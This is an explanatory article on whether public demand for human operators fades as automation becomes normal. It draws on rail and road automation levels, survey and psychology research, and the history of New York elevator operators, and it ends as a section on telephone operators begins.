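# How public demand for human operators changes as automation becomes normal

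## Human operators and how demand for them is measured

Public demand for human operators is the wish to have a person present when a machine is operating. Someone who rides an elevator without thinking about who runs it may still refuse a taxi without a driver, though elevators once had operators too. The question is whether the wish for an operator fades as people get used to a machine. The answer also matters for newer laws that require a person to oversee AI systems, since support for those laws may come partly from the same wish.

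A human operator is a person who is present and able to control the machine while it runs, such as a driver, a pilot or an elevator operator. An attendant is also on board or on site, but their job is to help people and handle emergencies, and they do not normally control the machine. Someone who says they want "staff" on a train may mean an operator or an attendant.

Demand also varies by machine. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, surveyed roughly 2,000 US drivers a year about full automation in different vehicles for *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*. Comfort with automated subways and trains rose over the period, while comfort with automated taxis, buses and private cars fell. A finding about trains may therefore not apply to cars.

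### How the person leaves the machine

Automation usually replaces operators in stages. Typically the operator first controls the machine, then watches while it controls itself. An attendant may then take the operator's place. After that, the only person involved may be a remote supervisor, who watches one or more machines and can advise, stop or direct them. In the final stage, nobody watches. Systems often skip stages, and many stay at one for decades.

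Railways classify automation by grade, from GoA0 to GoA4. *Implications of Increasing Grade of Automation* (Keevill, 2017) describes how work moves from the driver to the system as the grade rises. At GoA0 the driver does everything, including keeping a safe distance from the train ahead. GoA1 adds a system that brakes the train if it goes too fast or too far. At GoA2 the system accelerates and brakes, while a driver in the cab watches the track and typically closes the doors and starts the train. London's Victoria line has run this way since 1968. At GoA3 there is no driver in the cab, and an attendant is free to walk through the train. Because the attendant may be away from the front of the train, the railway has to keep people and objects off the track or install equipment that detects them. GoA4, or unattended train operation, needs no staff on board.

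The distinction between operator and attendant is unclear at GoA3. Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research body, describes an attendant who can take control in an emergency. The current international standard, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), defines a "train operator" as someone on board who drives the train or can drive it when something goes wrong. By that definition, some attendants are operators even when they are not driving.

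The usual scale for automation in road vehicles runs from level 0 to level 5 and comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Up to level 2, a person is the driver, even if the car steers and sets its own speed, because the person must watch the road and step in when needed. At level 3, the car does all the driving in limited conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when the car alerts them. A level 4 car also drives itself only in set conditions, such as a particular district or fair weather, but it can bring itself to safety when something fails, so everyone inside is a passenger. A level 5 car has no such limits on where or when it can drive itself. Robotaxis, which are self-driving taxis that normally have nobody in the driver's seat, work at level 4.

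| Step | Person involved | Rail grade | Road level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in control | Driver moves and stops the vehicle | GoA0, GoA1 | 0, 1 |
| Operator monitoring | Driver watches, or stands ready to take over | GoA2 | 2, 3 |
| Attendant | Staff on board, not normally driving | GoA3 | None of its own; possible at 4 and 5 |
| Remote supervisor | Someone elsewhere who can advise, stop or direct | GoA4 | 4 and 5, where the company employs one |
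| Nobody | No one on board or watching | None of its own | None of its own |

Neither scale has a level that matches the bottom row. At GoA4, the rail standard allows staff in a control centre to manage emergencies. For road vehicles, SAE International distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes, from remote assistance, in which the car keeps driving and the person only advises. In one SAE example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. An ordinary elevator is closer to the bottom row than a metro or a robotaxi, because nobody watches it unless a passenger presses the alarm.

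A grade or level is also a less reliable guide to staffing than it seems. Community of Metros' *Research*, from a group of metros that compare their practices, uses the term "Attended GoA4" for lines that can run unattended but keep an attendant on every train for other reasons, such as customer service. The road levels similarly describe the role that the design gives to a person, not what the person does, so someone who stops paying attention can still count as the driver under the standard.

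### Four measures of demand

Most of the evidence is stated demand, meaning answers to surveys. In *Acceptability of Autonomous Trains in Europe*, Borsci, Kusumastuti and colleagues surveyed 519 residents of 23 European countries in 2025. Of these, 36% preferred GoA2 (a driver in the cab), 47% GoA3 (no driver in the cab, but staff on board) and only 7% GoA4 (no staff on board). So 83% preferred a train with staff on board, but 54% preferred one with no driver in the cab. The respondents were mostly paid members of an online panel, 61% were men, and their average age was 37, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to European opinion.

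Earlier surveys in the same review show the same split. Cogan and colleagues found that 65% of respondents in Germany supported driverless trains, but that respondents still strongly preferred to have staff on board. In Australia, Fraszczyk and Mulley found that more than 60% wanted a fully automated train to keep a driver's cabin, even where it would serve no practical purpose. Surveys that offer only a choice between a driver and no driver will miss most of this split.

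What people use is stronger evidence, provided they have a choice. People who can hail either a robotaxi or a taxi with a driver reveal a preference when they choose, though price and waiting time also affect the choice. Passengers on an unattended metro show only that they prefer it to the bus, the car or staying at home, so many of them may still want staff even if the trains are full.

Willingness to pay is what people would give up, in money or time, to have an operator. Surveys rarely measure it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety asked drivers which level of automation they would be most comfortable with "if cost were no barrier", which excludes price from the answer. Many people may want a driver, but not enough to pay a higher fare. If so, stated preference and willingness to pay will diverge as soon as the driverless version becomes cheaper.

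Political action covers laws, votes, strikes and campaigns. It has the most direct effect on whether operators stay, but it may be the least representative, because a small group with a lot at stake can outweigh a large one with a mild preference. Drivers who strike to keep drivers are protecting their own jobs, which may or may not be what passengers want. Keevill lists the risk that riders perceive, the risk that politicians perceive and the fears of labour unions as separate obstacles to automation, and one can weaken while another grows.

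### Acceptability and acceptance

Schade and Schlag (2003) distinguished acceptability, people's judgement of something before they have used it, from acceptance, their judgement afterwards. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2023) take up this distinction in *Instrument for the assessment of road user automated vehicle acceptance*. Acceptance in this sense includes behaviour as well as attitudes. Adell, Várhelyi and Nilsson likewise note that writers sometimes use "acceptability" when a driver has no practical experience of a system, for instance while engineers are still developing it.

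Researchers often ignore the distinction. Nordhoff and colleagues observe that studies of automated vehicles typically say "acceptance" whether or not the respondents have ever been near one. *The determinants of acceptability and behavioural intention of automated vehicles*, a review of 113 studies, found that it was unclear what many of them measured and that their measures varied too much to compare easily. This matters for claims that demand is fading, because if an early survey polled people who had never seen the machine and a later one polled its riders, the difference between their results reflects both the passage of time and exposure to the machine (having seen, lived alongside or ridden in it).

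Road pricing offers a well-documented example of the gap, though it involves no automation. Stockholm ran a seven-month trial of a congestion charge in 2006 and held a referendum seven weeks after it ended. According to Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020), a poll just before the trial found 43% of the city's voters in favour, and 53% voted for the charge in the referendum. A poll and a referendum are different measures, so the ten-point difference should not all be counted as changed minds. But *Explaining differences in acceptability before and acceptance after the implementation* (Schuitema, Steg and Forward, 2010), which gave respondents a questionnaire before and after the trial, also found higher support afterwards.

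Their results suggest that people had predicted the effects poorly. University of Aberdeen's *Congestion charging more likely to be accepted if public experience trial period*, a summary of the research, reports that 62% of participants said congestion had fallen more than they expected, and 48% said they had overestimated the cost. Edinburgh, by contrast, voted before any charge began, and Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging* reports that a clear majority rejected it. The two cities differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

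The 7% preference for unattended trains in the European survey is a measure of acceptability. About 37% of respondents had experience of some autonomous system, but passenger trains without staff hardly exist outside metros and airports, so nearly everyone was guessing what such a journey would be like. Their guesses could have been too negative, as they were in Stockholm, or too positive, since a person filling in a questionnaire may not picture being stuck in a tunnel with no staff on board.

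### Three ways demand can fall

If a city's trains lose their drivers over forty years and public support for keeping drivers also disappears, one possible explanation is that individuals changed their minds. Researchers can establish this only by questioning the same people twice, which they seldom do. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety compared the answers of 316 drivers who took part in its survey in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Among those who first preferred no automation, 48.5% later chose a higher level, while 57.1% of those who first preferred level 5 later chose a lower one.

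Some of that movement towards the middle would appear even if nobody's opinion had changed, because a careless answer at the end of a scale can only move inwards. But such noise should move about as many people up as down, and the foundation's figures for all six starting levels combined show that about 23% moved up and 35% moved down. The wish to keep a human driver therefore seems to have grown in this group, which does not represent the whole country. However, the driver here is the respondent, and wanting to keep driving one's own car is not quite the same as wanting a train to have a human driver.

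Demand can also fall without anyone changing their mind, as younger people replace older ones. In the same American surveys, drivers aged 60 and over tended to prefer level 2, while younger drivers favoured levels 4 and 5. If today's young people keep those views, demand for drivers will shrink over several decades. But people may grow more cautious with age, and a single survey cannot separate the effect of being young from the effect of being born later. The evidence for an age gap is also mixed. Among the train studies that Borsci and colleagues review, Morast and colleagues found the lowest acceptability among people aged 60 and over, but Pakusch and Bossauer found that age had no significant influence on the intention to use autonomous transport.

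Finally, the staffed option can disappear without anyone asking the passengers. *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020), published by UITP, the international association of public transport operators, counts a metro line as fully automated only if it was designed to run without staff on board, and lists the absence of a driver's cabin as a defining feature. Riders of such a line cannot choose a train with a driver. Conversions of existing lines made up less than 7% of the growth in automated lines that UITP expected by 2028, and new lines and extensions made up the rest, so in most cases there was never a driver for riders to defend. With no strike, vote or survey question, the visible signs of demand may then fade quickly while riders' preference stays the same. Testing this would require asking riders of an unattended line whether they would take a staffed train if one were available.

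Explanations of the change repeatedly cite four possible causes. People may stop wanting an operator because the machine builds up a good safety record, without drivers' lapses of attention. They may stop because the automated service is more convenient, since trains come more often and a railway can send them out without waiting for a driver. Habit alone may be enough. *The unexpected "yes"* (Eliasson and Jonsson, 2011) examines the hypothesis that acceptability rises with familiarity. Or owners may remove operators to save money, whatever the public thinks. Keevill expects a significant overall saving even after a railway has hired extra security, station and maintenance staff.

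## Why demand might fade or persist: theories and controlled experiments

Habit alone can end demand for human operators only if repeated exposure to a machine makes people like it, or at least stop minding it. Psychologists have tested that idea since the 1960s, along with theories that predict lasting resistance. Most of their experiments use nonsense words, exam forecasts or imagined taxi rides instead of real journeys, so they are better evidence of why demand might change than of how much it will.

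### Repeated exposure

The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like something more just from encountering it repeatedly. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) showed 72 people unfamiliar "Turkish" words. Each person saw ten of the words between one and 25 times, saying them aloud, and never saw two others. They then guessed, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each word meant something bad or good. Different people saw different words most often, so a pleasant-sounding word could not produce the result by itself. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them twice or less. The same was true of all but one of the imitation Chinese characters Zajonc tested, which people only looked at.

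Zajonc plotted the ratings against the logarithm of the number of exposures. On that scale, going from one exposure to five is the same distance as going from five to 25. If feelings about driverless trains follow the same pattern, most of the change comes in the first few rides, and a daily commuter's feelings would stop changing within weeks. Liking also tends to level off after many repetitions and can then fall, perhaps because people get bored. Mere exposure therefore works too fast to explain a decline in demand that lasts decades, unless most people first encounter the automation late in that period.

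The words in these experiments were also neutral, whereas a driverless taxi may frighten people. In *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (2020), Mrkva and Van Boven found that exposure makes opinions more extreme as well as more favourable. For something people already dislike, those two effects work against each other. The researchers also found that liking depended on how often people saw something relative to the things around it, while the absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. Their experiments used pictures on a screen and may not apply to city streets, but the finding suggests that a few robotaxis among thousands of ordinary cars would win people over slowly.

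Attention seems to matter too. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* reports six experiments in which liking grew more when people rehearsed what they had seen. Passengers who never think about their train may therefore not grow fonder of it, but they may still stop objecting to it. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025), in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, replicated an earlier finding that people condemn a false news story less once they have seen it repeatedly. Their study was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before seeing any results. Its subject is far from transport, but it shows that repetition can weaken an objection even to something nobody would expect people to grow fond of.

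### Unfamiliar and dreaded risks

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1987 that people judge a hazard by its death rate but also by how new and poorly understood it is and how much they dread it. They dread it more if it seems uncontrollable or potentially catastrophic. Novelty should wear off as a machine stays in service, while dread of a catastrophe may remain. Slovic also argued that people see an accident in an unfamiliar system as a warning of worse to come, but see a train wreck as a familiar kind of misfortune. On this view, a crash matters much more in the first year of a robotaxi service than in the twentieth.

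In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent tested whether fear explains resistance to self-driving cars. They asked 292 students in China to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average human driver. The students rated their fear and dread, their trust, and how acceptable they found the risk. They found the self-driving car's risk less acceptable, and lower trust statistically explained the difference, while fear and dread did not. In a further experiment, both trust and negative feeling helped explain why people were less willing to ride in self-driving cars. If dread fades first, passengers may start riding while still thinking the risk is too high. Opinion surveys and passenger counts would then give different dates for the decline in demand for human drivers.

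### Adoption through other people

In Everett Rogers's theory of the diffusion of innovations, change spreads from person to person instead of arising within each person separately. A few enthusiasts adopt something new, others copy them, and the doubtful follow once most people they know have done so. Plotted over time, the share of adopters forms an S-shaped curve, often modelled with the logistic formula. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, F grows each year at a rate of r × F × (1 − F), where r measures how quickly people influence each other. Growth is slow at first because there are few people to copy, and slow at the end because few are left to persuade. Going from 10% to 90% of eventual adopters takes about 4.4/r years, so an r of 0.44 gives ten years.

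The formula gives the shape of the adoption curve but not its timing, because r differs between technologies. The final number of adopters may also be well below the whole population. The formula describes use, which can spread even while many riders would still prefer a driver.

Some evidence supports the idea that people follow each other. Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, analysed answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries about level 3 cars, which drive themselves in limited conditions. The best predictors of wanting to use one were expecting it to be useful, thinking that people who matter to the respondent would approve, and expecting to enjoy it. Experience with features such as parking assistance was only a weak predictor. This is slight evidence against exposure as the main cause, though using a parking aid is not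 much like riding without a driver. The answers also concern intentions, so they cannot show whether actual use will follow an S-curve.

### Seeing a machine make mistakes

Contact with a machine can also make people trust it less. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. The best-known experiments on it are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In one, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw how far off each one was. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and saw their errors, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide a bonus of up to $10.

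People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, although human errors on this kind of task were 15–29% larger than the model's. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. In another version, 1,036 people predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Those who had watched the model were again less likely to choose it, even though human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

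Another 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, a choice closer to a passenger's. Seeing the model perform made them less likely to choose it too, but they still chose it more often than people deciding between the model's forecasts and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues caution against comparing separate experiments, but suggest that aversion may be stronger among people the algorithm threatens to replace. If so, drivers could oppose automation for longer than passengers do.

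How far this applies to vehicles depends on what riders see. The model's predictions were off by about 23 percentile points on average, and participants saw every error, whereas most robotaxi passengers see the car reach their destination. An uneventful ride might therefore build trust, while an abrupt stop or a crash would reduce trust in the machine more than the same mistake would reduce trust in a driver. The theory predicts a decline with setbacks, but not when the decline will end. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people must be won over at some margin of superiority, but halving the error was not enough to do so.

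Giving people a little control over a model's forecasts can make them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) told 288 people that a model predicted students' maths scores with an average error of 17.5 percentile points. When people could not alter the forecasts, 32% chose the model. This rose to 76% when they could move each forecast by up to ten points, and to 73% when they could overrule ten forecasts out of 20. Those allowed to move forecasts by up to ten points moved them by less than five on average. In a later experiment, the amount of adjustment allowed made no difference to how many people chose the model, and being able to adjust it kept people from losing confidence after it made mistakes.

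For transport, this suggests that a stop button or a call to a remote supervisor could meet much of the demand for an operator. The effect may be smaller where intervening is itself dangerous, since deciding whether to stop a train in a tunnel is harder than adjusting a forecast at a desk. The finding also suggests that nominal oversight, in which a person has little real power to intervene, could satisfy people who want a human in charge.

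Recent experiments make algorithm aversion look less general. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reviews early studies that consistently found it and later ones with mixed results, including some in which people preferred algorithms. In Antoniou's own preregistered experiment, participants judged whether answers to five economics questions were correct. Some were told that economists had written the answers, others that AI chatbots had. Participants did not favour the answers attributed to economists. This is consistent with the 2015 result, because these participants had not first watched the chatbots make mistakes. In 2015, too, people who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in human forecasts.

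Antoniou distinguishes two sources of aversion. People may believe that a machine is less able, or they may dislike relying on one even if it is equally able. Evidence of good performance should reduce aversion that comes from belief but not aversion that comes from dislike. Many experiments cannot separate the two. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public failed to follow correct algorithmic advice 45.1% of the time, and a sample from the US military academy at West Point did so 44.4% of the time. The similar rates give no sign that a military education helps. But the measure counts every failure to follow correct advice, so it does not distinguish belief from dislike.

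### Lack of control

In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits. He concluded that people accept risks roughly a thousand times greater when they choose an activity, such as skiing, than when someone else imposes the risk on them. His method assumed that society had already settled on a reasonable balance of risks and benefits, which is doubtful for hazards that people do not know about or cannot avoid. Later researchers extended the idea from choice to control over the risk, such as a driver's ability to slow down, which a passenger lacks.

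Resistance that comes from a lack of control should not fade with experience, because a passenger has no more control on the thousandth ride than on the first. Lack of control can explain why people want to keep driving their own cars, as many in the AAA Foundation's surveys did. But it is a much weaker explanation for why someone would prefer a taxi with a driver, because passengers do not control the driver either. It could still apply if passengers feel that they could talk to the driver or ask them to stop.

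### How much safer a machine must be

Many people say they want machines to be far safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people in China whether they could accept various accident rates, with one group considering ordinary cars and the other self-driving cars. They compared the rates that equal shares of each group would accept and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as ordinary ones. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 549 South Koreans similar questions and got a ratio of 5.5 for fatal accidents, compared with 4.7 in the Chinese data.

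The same answers give reason to doubt that people would act on these standards. Half the Koreans would accept about a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of dying in ordinary traffic, but the actual risk was more than eight times as high. Liu and colleagues point out that people put up with more danger than they call acceptable because they need to travel. They might do the same with robotaxis.

One explanation for the high standards is that people overrate their own driving. Someone who thinks they are much safer than average would see a car that is slightly safer than average as a step down. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked 1,745 Americans how safe a hired car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would accept a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the average driver's accidents. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear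 if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated their own driving more highly required a safer self-driving car.

If a few bad drivers cause many of the accidents, most drivers can be safer than average. A second survey therefore asked 896 people how they ranked among all drivers, since only half can be in the top half. The median answer was the 76th percentile.

In a third study, with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues told half the participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants ranked their own driving at about the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for the rest, and they also set a lower safety standard for human drivers. Their standard for self-driving cars did not change significantly. Across the whole study, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. People who think they drive well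 therefore tend to demand more of machines, but that belief may not cause the demand.

If each person has a fixed safety threshold for accepting automated vehicles, demand for drivers should fall as the safety record improves, until only people who insist on perfection still want human drivers. Some public campaigns set the threshold very high. Families for Safe Streets, an American group representing crash victims and their families, proposed in June 2026 that automated vehicles be at least ten times safer than human drivers before full commercial use, according to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*.

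People may also care about how a machine fails. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working, while the other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. People preferred the less effective one, apparently because harm from something meant to protect them felt like a betrayal. A crash may therefore damage trust more after a company has advertised its safety. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a related thought experiment in which automation cuts yearly road deaths in the US from 40,000 to 10,000, but all the remaining deaths have something in common. The public might well reject that trade.

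Nearly all of this research examines how dangerous machines seem. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out that researchers seldom ask how dangerous other human drivers seem. It cites a study in which pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer the consequences of bad driving, viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. Demand for human drivers could therefore fall because people lose patience with them, even if the machines stay the same.

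### Someone to hold responsible

Some people may want an operator because a person can be held responsible for what happens. In that case a better safety record would not reduce the demand, since even a very safe machine cannot stand trial. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) lists moral or emotional qualms as a cause of aversion separate from the belief that people have unique skills. In a study that Antoniou reviews, Gogoll and Uhl found that people hesitate to hand moral decisions to a machine.

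That is indirect evidence about transport, where much of an operator's work involves no obvious moral decision. A better test would offer people two equally safe services and vary only whether a named person was liable for accidents. Some people might accept a remote supervisor, or a company that the law holds fully liable, in place of someone on board. Their demand for an operator could drop suddenly when the law changed, after years of experience had made no difference.

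### What each theory predicts

The theories disagree most about the effects of safety data and of losing the staffed option. The table shows the expected effect on people's wish for a human operator. Most entries apply a theory beyond the setting in which researchers tested it.

| Theory | Riding without incident | A crash | Published safety data | Losing the staffed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
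| Mere exposure | Falls, mostly in the first few rides | Little lasting effect if rides continue | No effect | Falls, because people ride more |
| Unfamiliarity and dread | Falls as novelty wears off | Rises sharply if the system is new, less if it is familiar | Falls somewhat, but dread may remain | Falls as the system becomes familiar |
| S-curve adoption | Falls, as riders influence others | Rises for a time, as fewer people recommend the service | Falls first among early adopters | Use rises at once; the wish may not change |
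| Algorithm aversion | Falls, unless riders notice mistakes | Rises more than after a similar human error | Falls only slightly | Persists, unless riders get some control |
| Lack of control | No effect | Rises | Little effect | Rises, because the risk is no longer a choice |
| High safety threshold | Little effect | Rises if it changes the perceived accident rate | Falls as the record passes each person's threshold | No effect |
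| Responsible person | No effect | Rises if nobody answers for it | No effect | Persists, or turns into demand for legal liability |

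## Elevator and telephone operators: the historical record

By about 1900, manufacturers were selling elevators that passengers could run by pressing a button, yet large American buildings went on employing elevator operators into the 1950s. Early automatic elevators could not cope with a busy building, which explains more of the delay than passengers' fear does. Some passengers probably were afraid, though, and a popular account attributes the delay to that fear. Henn's report for the American broadcaster NPR, *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, describes passengers who hated the new elevators until a 1945 strike pushed the industry to win them over. In it, the elevator historian Lee Gray recalls people who "walked in and looked and walked right back out" to find the operator.

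### Push-button elevators before 1950

*The History of Operatorless Elevators*, Gray's series of articles in Elevator World, traces electric push-button control to an 1886 patent. The user had to hold the button down until the car reached the right floor. Later inventors gave each floor its own button, which needed only one press. Otis, the largest American manufacturer, sold an automatic elevator for private houses from 1898. In its January 1902 brochure, according to Elevator World, Otis showed a young girl on tiptoe reaching for a button and promised that a child could operate the car safely.

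Passengers on these elevators had to call the car, press a button, and open and close the doors themselves, both when getting in and when getting out. The car could handle only one call at a time, and it had to travel slowly to stop reliably level with the floor. These limits were tolerable in a house or a small apartment building, but in an office tower at nine in the morning they would have left crowds waiting in the lobby.

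Otis solved part of the problem in 1925 with "collective control", in which one car picks up everyone travelling in the same direction. Its engineers designed versions with and without an operator. In one of the versions with an operator, the operator pressed the floor buttons, worked the doors and started the car, and the rest was automatic. The control panel still had a safety switch, an emergency switch and several others, which Elevator World takes as a sign that the inventors were reluctant to remove the operator from large buildings.

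In the version without an operator, passengers still opened and closed the doors by hand. Power-operated doors were available by then, but Gray suggests that engineers may have thought them too crude to use unattended. Some busy buildings employed an operator for the morning, noon and evening rush hours and let passengers run the same car the rest of the day.

That arrangement is evidence that fear was not the main obstacle. A nervous passenger would presumably want an operator most when riding alone, but buildings first stopped using operators where traffic was light and people often rode alone. However, residents who used the same small elevator every day may have been calmer than visitors to an office tower.

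Owners also had a financial reason to remove operators long before the strike. A 1926 article in *The American Architect* listed salary savings among the most important benefits of automatic elevators, and added that an automatic car never loafs in the hallway or forgets to stop at a floor. An Otis speaker told building owners in 1927 that two elevators running day and night needed four operators, at a cost of about $4,000 a year.

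### The 1945 strike

On September 24, 1945, about 15,000 workers in New York's commercial buildings went on strike, including elevator operators, doormen, porters, firemen and maintenance workers. According to *Working Class New York* (Freeman, 2021), more than 1.5 million people milled around the streets or stayed at home, and the economy lost an estimated $100 million. Henn reports $100 million in lost taxes, but Freeman puts the fall in federal tax collections at $8 million a day.

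The dispute was over whether owners would accept contract terms that a government labour panel had recommended, not over automation, since automatic elevators were still rare. The 1.5 million figure is also not a measure of how many people could not or would not manage without an operator. Freeman notes that a quarter of a million clothing union members stayed out because they would not cross a picket line. After five days the governor pressed both sides to accept arbitration, and the arbitrator's terms favoured the strikers.

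The 1945 strike may well have had some effect on building owners, since it showed how completely their buildings depended on operators. In the popular story, it made owners demand automatic elevators, and the industry then persuaded the public to accept them. But New York operators had gone on strike before and kept their jobs for many years afterward. The Otago Daily Times reported in March 1936 that more than 10,000 strikers were returning to work in 2,500 buildings there after two weeks. The 1945 strike also ended with a ten-year peace agreement, according to *Our History*, the union SEIU 32BJ's own account. If the agreement held, owners had less reason to fear a strike during the years when automatic elevators were spreading.

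In a thesis on the New York strikes, Parziale (2021) argues that employers responded to the solidarity of that period by securing the Taft-Hartley Act. This 1947 law restricted sympathy strikes and mass picketing.

There is even less evidence that the strike changed passengers' minds. Henn credits several reassuring features: a stop button, a telephone, a recorded voice, and advertisements with children and grandmothers. Most of these predated the strike. Otis's 1902 brochure already showed children and a stop button, and Elevator World's *Elevator Telephony* dates telephones in elevators to about 1899, although they spread slowly. Only the recorded voice was clearly new. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* reports that Otis's rival Westinghouse introduced its "Phantom Voice" in a New York office building in the summer of 1954, almost nine years after the strike.

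### Automatic elevators reach office buildings

The equipment that made operators unnecessary in large buildings arrived around 1950. Otis's Autotronic system controlled elevators as a group, sending more cars up in the morning and more down at the end of the day. The Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011) identifies the Atlantic Refining building in Dallas as the first new office building to use it, a few months before one in New Orleans. Time's *Goods & Services* reported an installation in Evanston, Illinois, that Otis said made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time. None of these early installations was in New York, where the strike had taken place.

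The system in Evanston cost only 2½% more to install than elevators with operators, so in a new building the savings in wages would soon have covered the difference. Automatic doors may also have mattered. The elevator engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted in The Health Care Blog, dates them to 1948, two years before the first office elevators without operators. Power-operated doors had existed since the 1920s, so Nichols probably means doors that could safely open and close without an operator.

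Even people in the elevator trade were slow to foresee the end of operators. In May 1950 Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, applied for a patent on a system that would move operators out of the cars and into the lobby. Operators would watch passengers on closed-circuit television, ask which floor they wanted and send the car there. Shirley wanted to free up space in the cars but thought elevators with no operator at all were impractical in busy offices. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* recounts this, along with a 1952 newspaper report that operators expected to keep their jobs for many more years.

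Gray's article on talking elevators describes many passengers who struggled to go from watching an operator drive the car to running it themselves. The recorded voice told them to press the button for their floor, and what to do if they had pulled the emergency stop. It may have been meant to instruct passengers as much as to calm them. The stop button gave passengers a little control, similar to the control that made people more willing to rely on a forecasting model in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. But Otis's automatic elevators had had a stop button since at least 1902, so its introduction cannot explain a change in the 1950s.

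Operators then disappeared quickly. In Real Time 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), the president of the operators' union said New York had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963. These are round numbers from someone with a stake in the matter, but the decline was real. Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away* reports that the economist James Bessen compared the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census with those that remained in 2010, and attributed only the disappearance of elevator operators largely to automation.

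The Empire State Building is an example of how an owner decided to automate its elevators. In 1963 it employed 100 operators for 74 elevators. Its management planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators, dismiss 65 operators and recover the money within five years. The report of this plan gives no indication that anyone asked the tenants. Recovering the money in that time implies saving at least $6,150 a year for each operator dismissed.

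The role of safety is less clear. Elevator engineer Charles Lerch wrote in a 1953 patent application that automatic elevators were "substantially safer" because they did not depend on fallible human judgement to work the doors or stop level with the floor. But Lerch was trying to patent an accessory for them. Testing his claim would require accident rates per trip for automatic and operator-run elevators, and none of these histories gives them.

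### Protection from other passengers

Some passengers became afraid of each other once the operators were gone. The 1963 report describes young women who refused to board an empty car and waited until about half a dozen people were inside. No police figures showed that crime had risen, but some newer buildings had already put television cameras in their elevators for the doorman to watch. In 1953, the operators' union had reportedly campaigned to keep operators by arguing that they protected tenants from crime. Tenants, who had no jobs at stake, later raised the same concern.

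The landlords of two New York apartment buildings had to ask the state housing agency for permission to replace elevator operators, because the agency treated them as a service to tenants. Tenants at 71 Park Avenue objected that they would be less secure. The agency ruled against them in 1997, but only because the landlord would employ the former operators as doormen around the clock and install cameras (Landlord v. Tenant, *Landlord Can Replace Manually Operated Elevator with Automatic Elevator*). The landlord also had to keep the same number of employees.

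Tenants at 11 East 68th Street raised the same objection and lost in 2001. According to Landlord v. Tenant's *Landlord Can Switch to Automatic Elevators*, the doorman there could watch visitors on a monitor and make sure they got out only at the lobby when leaving. The tenants may also have wanted to keep a service they were used to, but their stated objection was about security, and the agency met it with staff and cameras.

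Demand for elevator attendants has lasted longest in parts of the New York subway. Five deep stations in upper Manhattan kept attendants after their elevators became automatic in the 1970s. Elevators are the main way to reach the platforms there, and passengers often wait for the car with an attendant in it. The transit authority cut the number of attendants in 2004 but kept one at each station after riders protested. It proposed removing the rest in 2007 and again in 2018, but backed down both times. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* describes further protests over a plan to reassign about two dozen attendants.

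Riders' objections and union pressure both contributed to those reversals, so the reversals do not show how many passengers care. But the protests came decades after the elevators stopped needing operators, when passengers had long been used to automatic elevators elsewhere. Some evidently still wanted company in a deep station. In San Francisco, the BART rail system employed elevator attendants at its Market Street stations in 2022 to keep passengers safe and the elevators clean.

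### Telephone operators

A 1926 Otis advertisement compared the company's new elevators to the dial telephone, which was also replacing operators. Callers had previously asked an operator to connect them. With a dial telephone, they dialed the number themselves and a mechanical switch made the connection.

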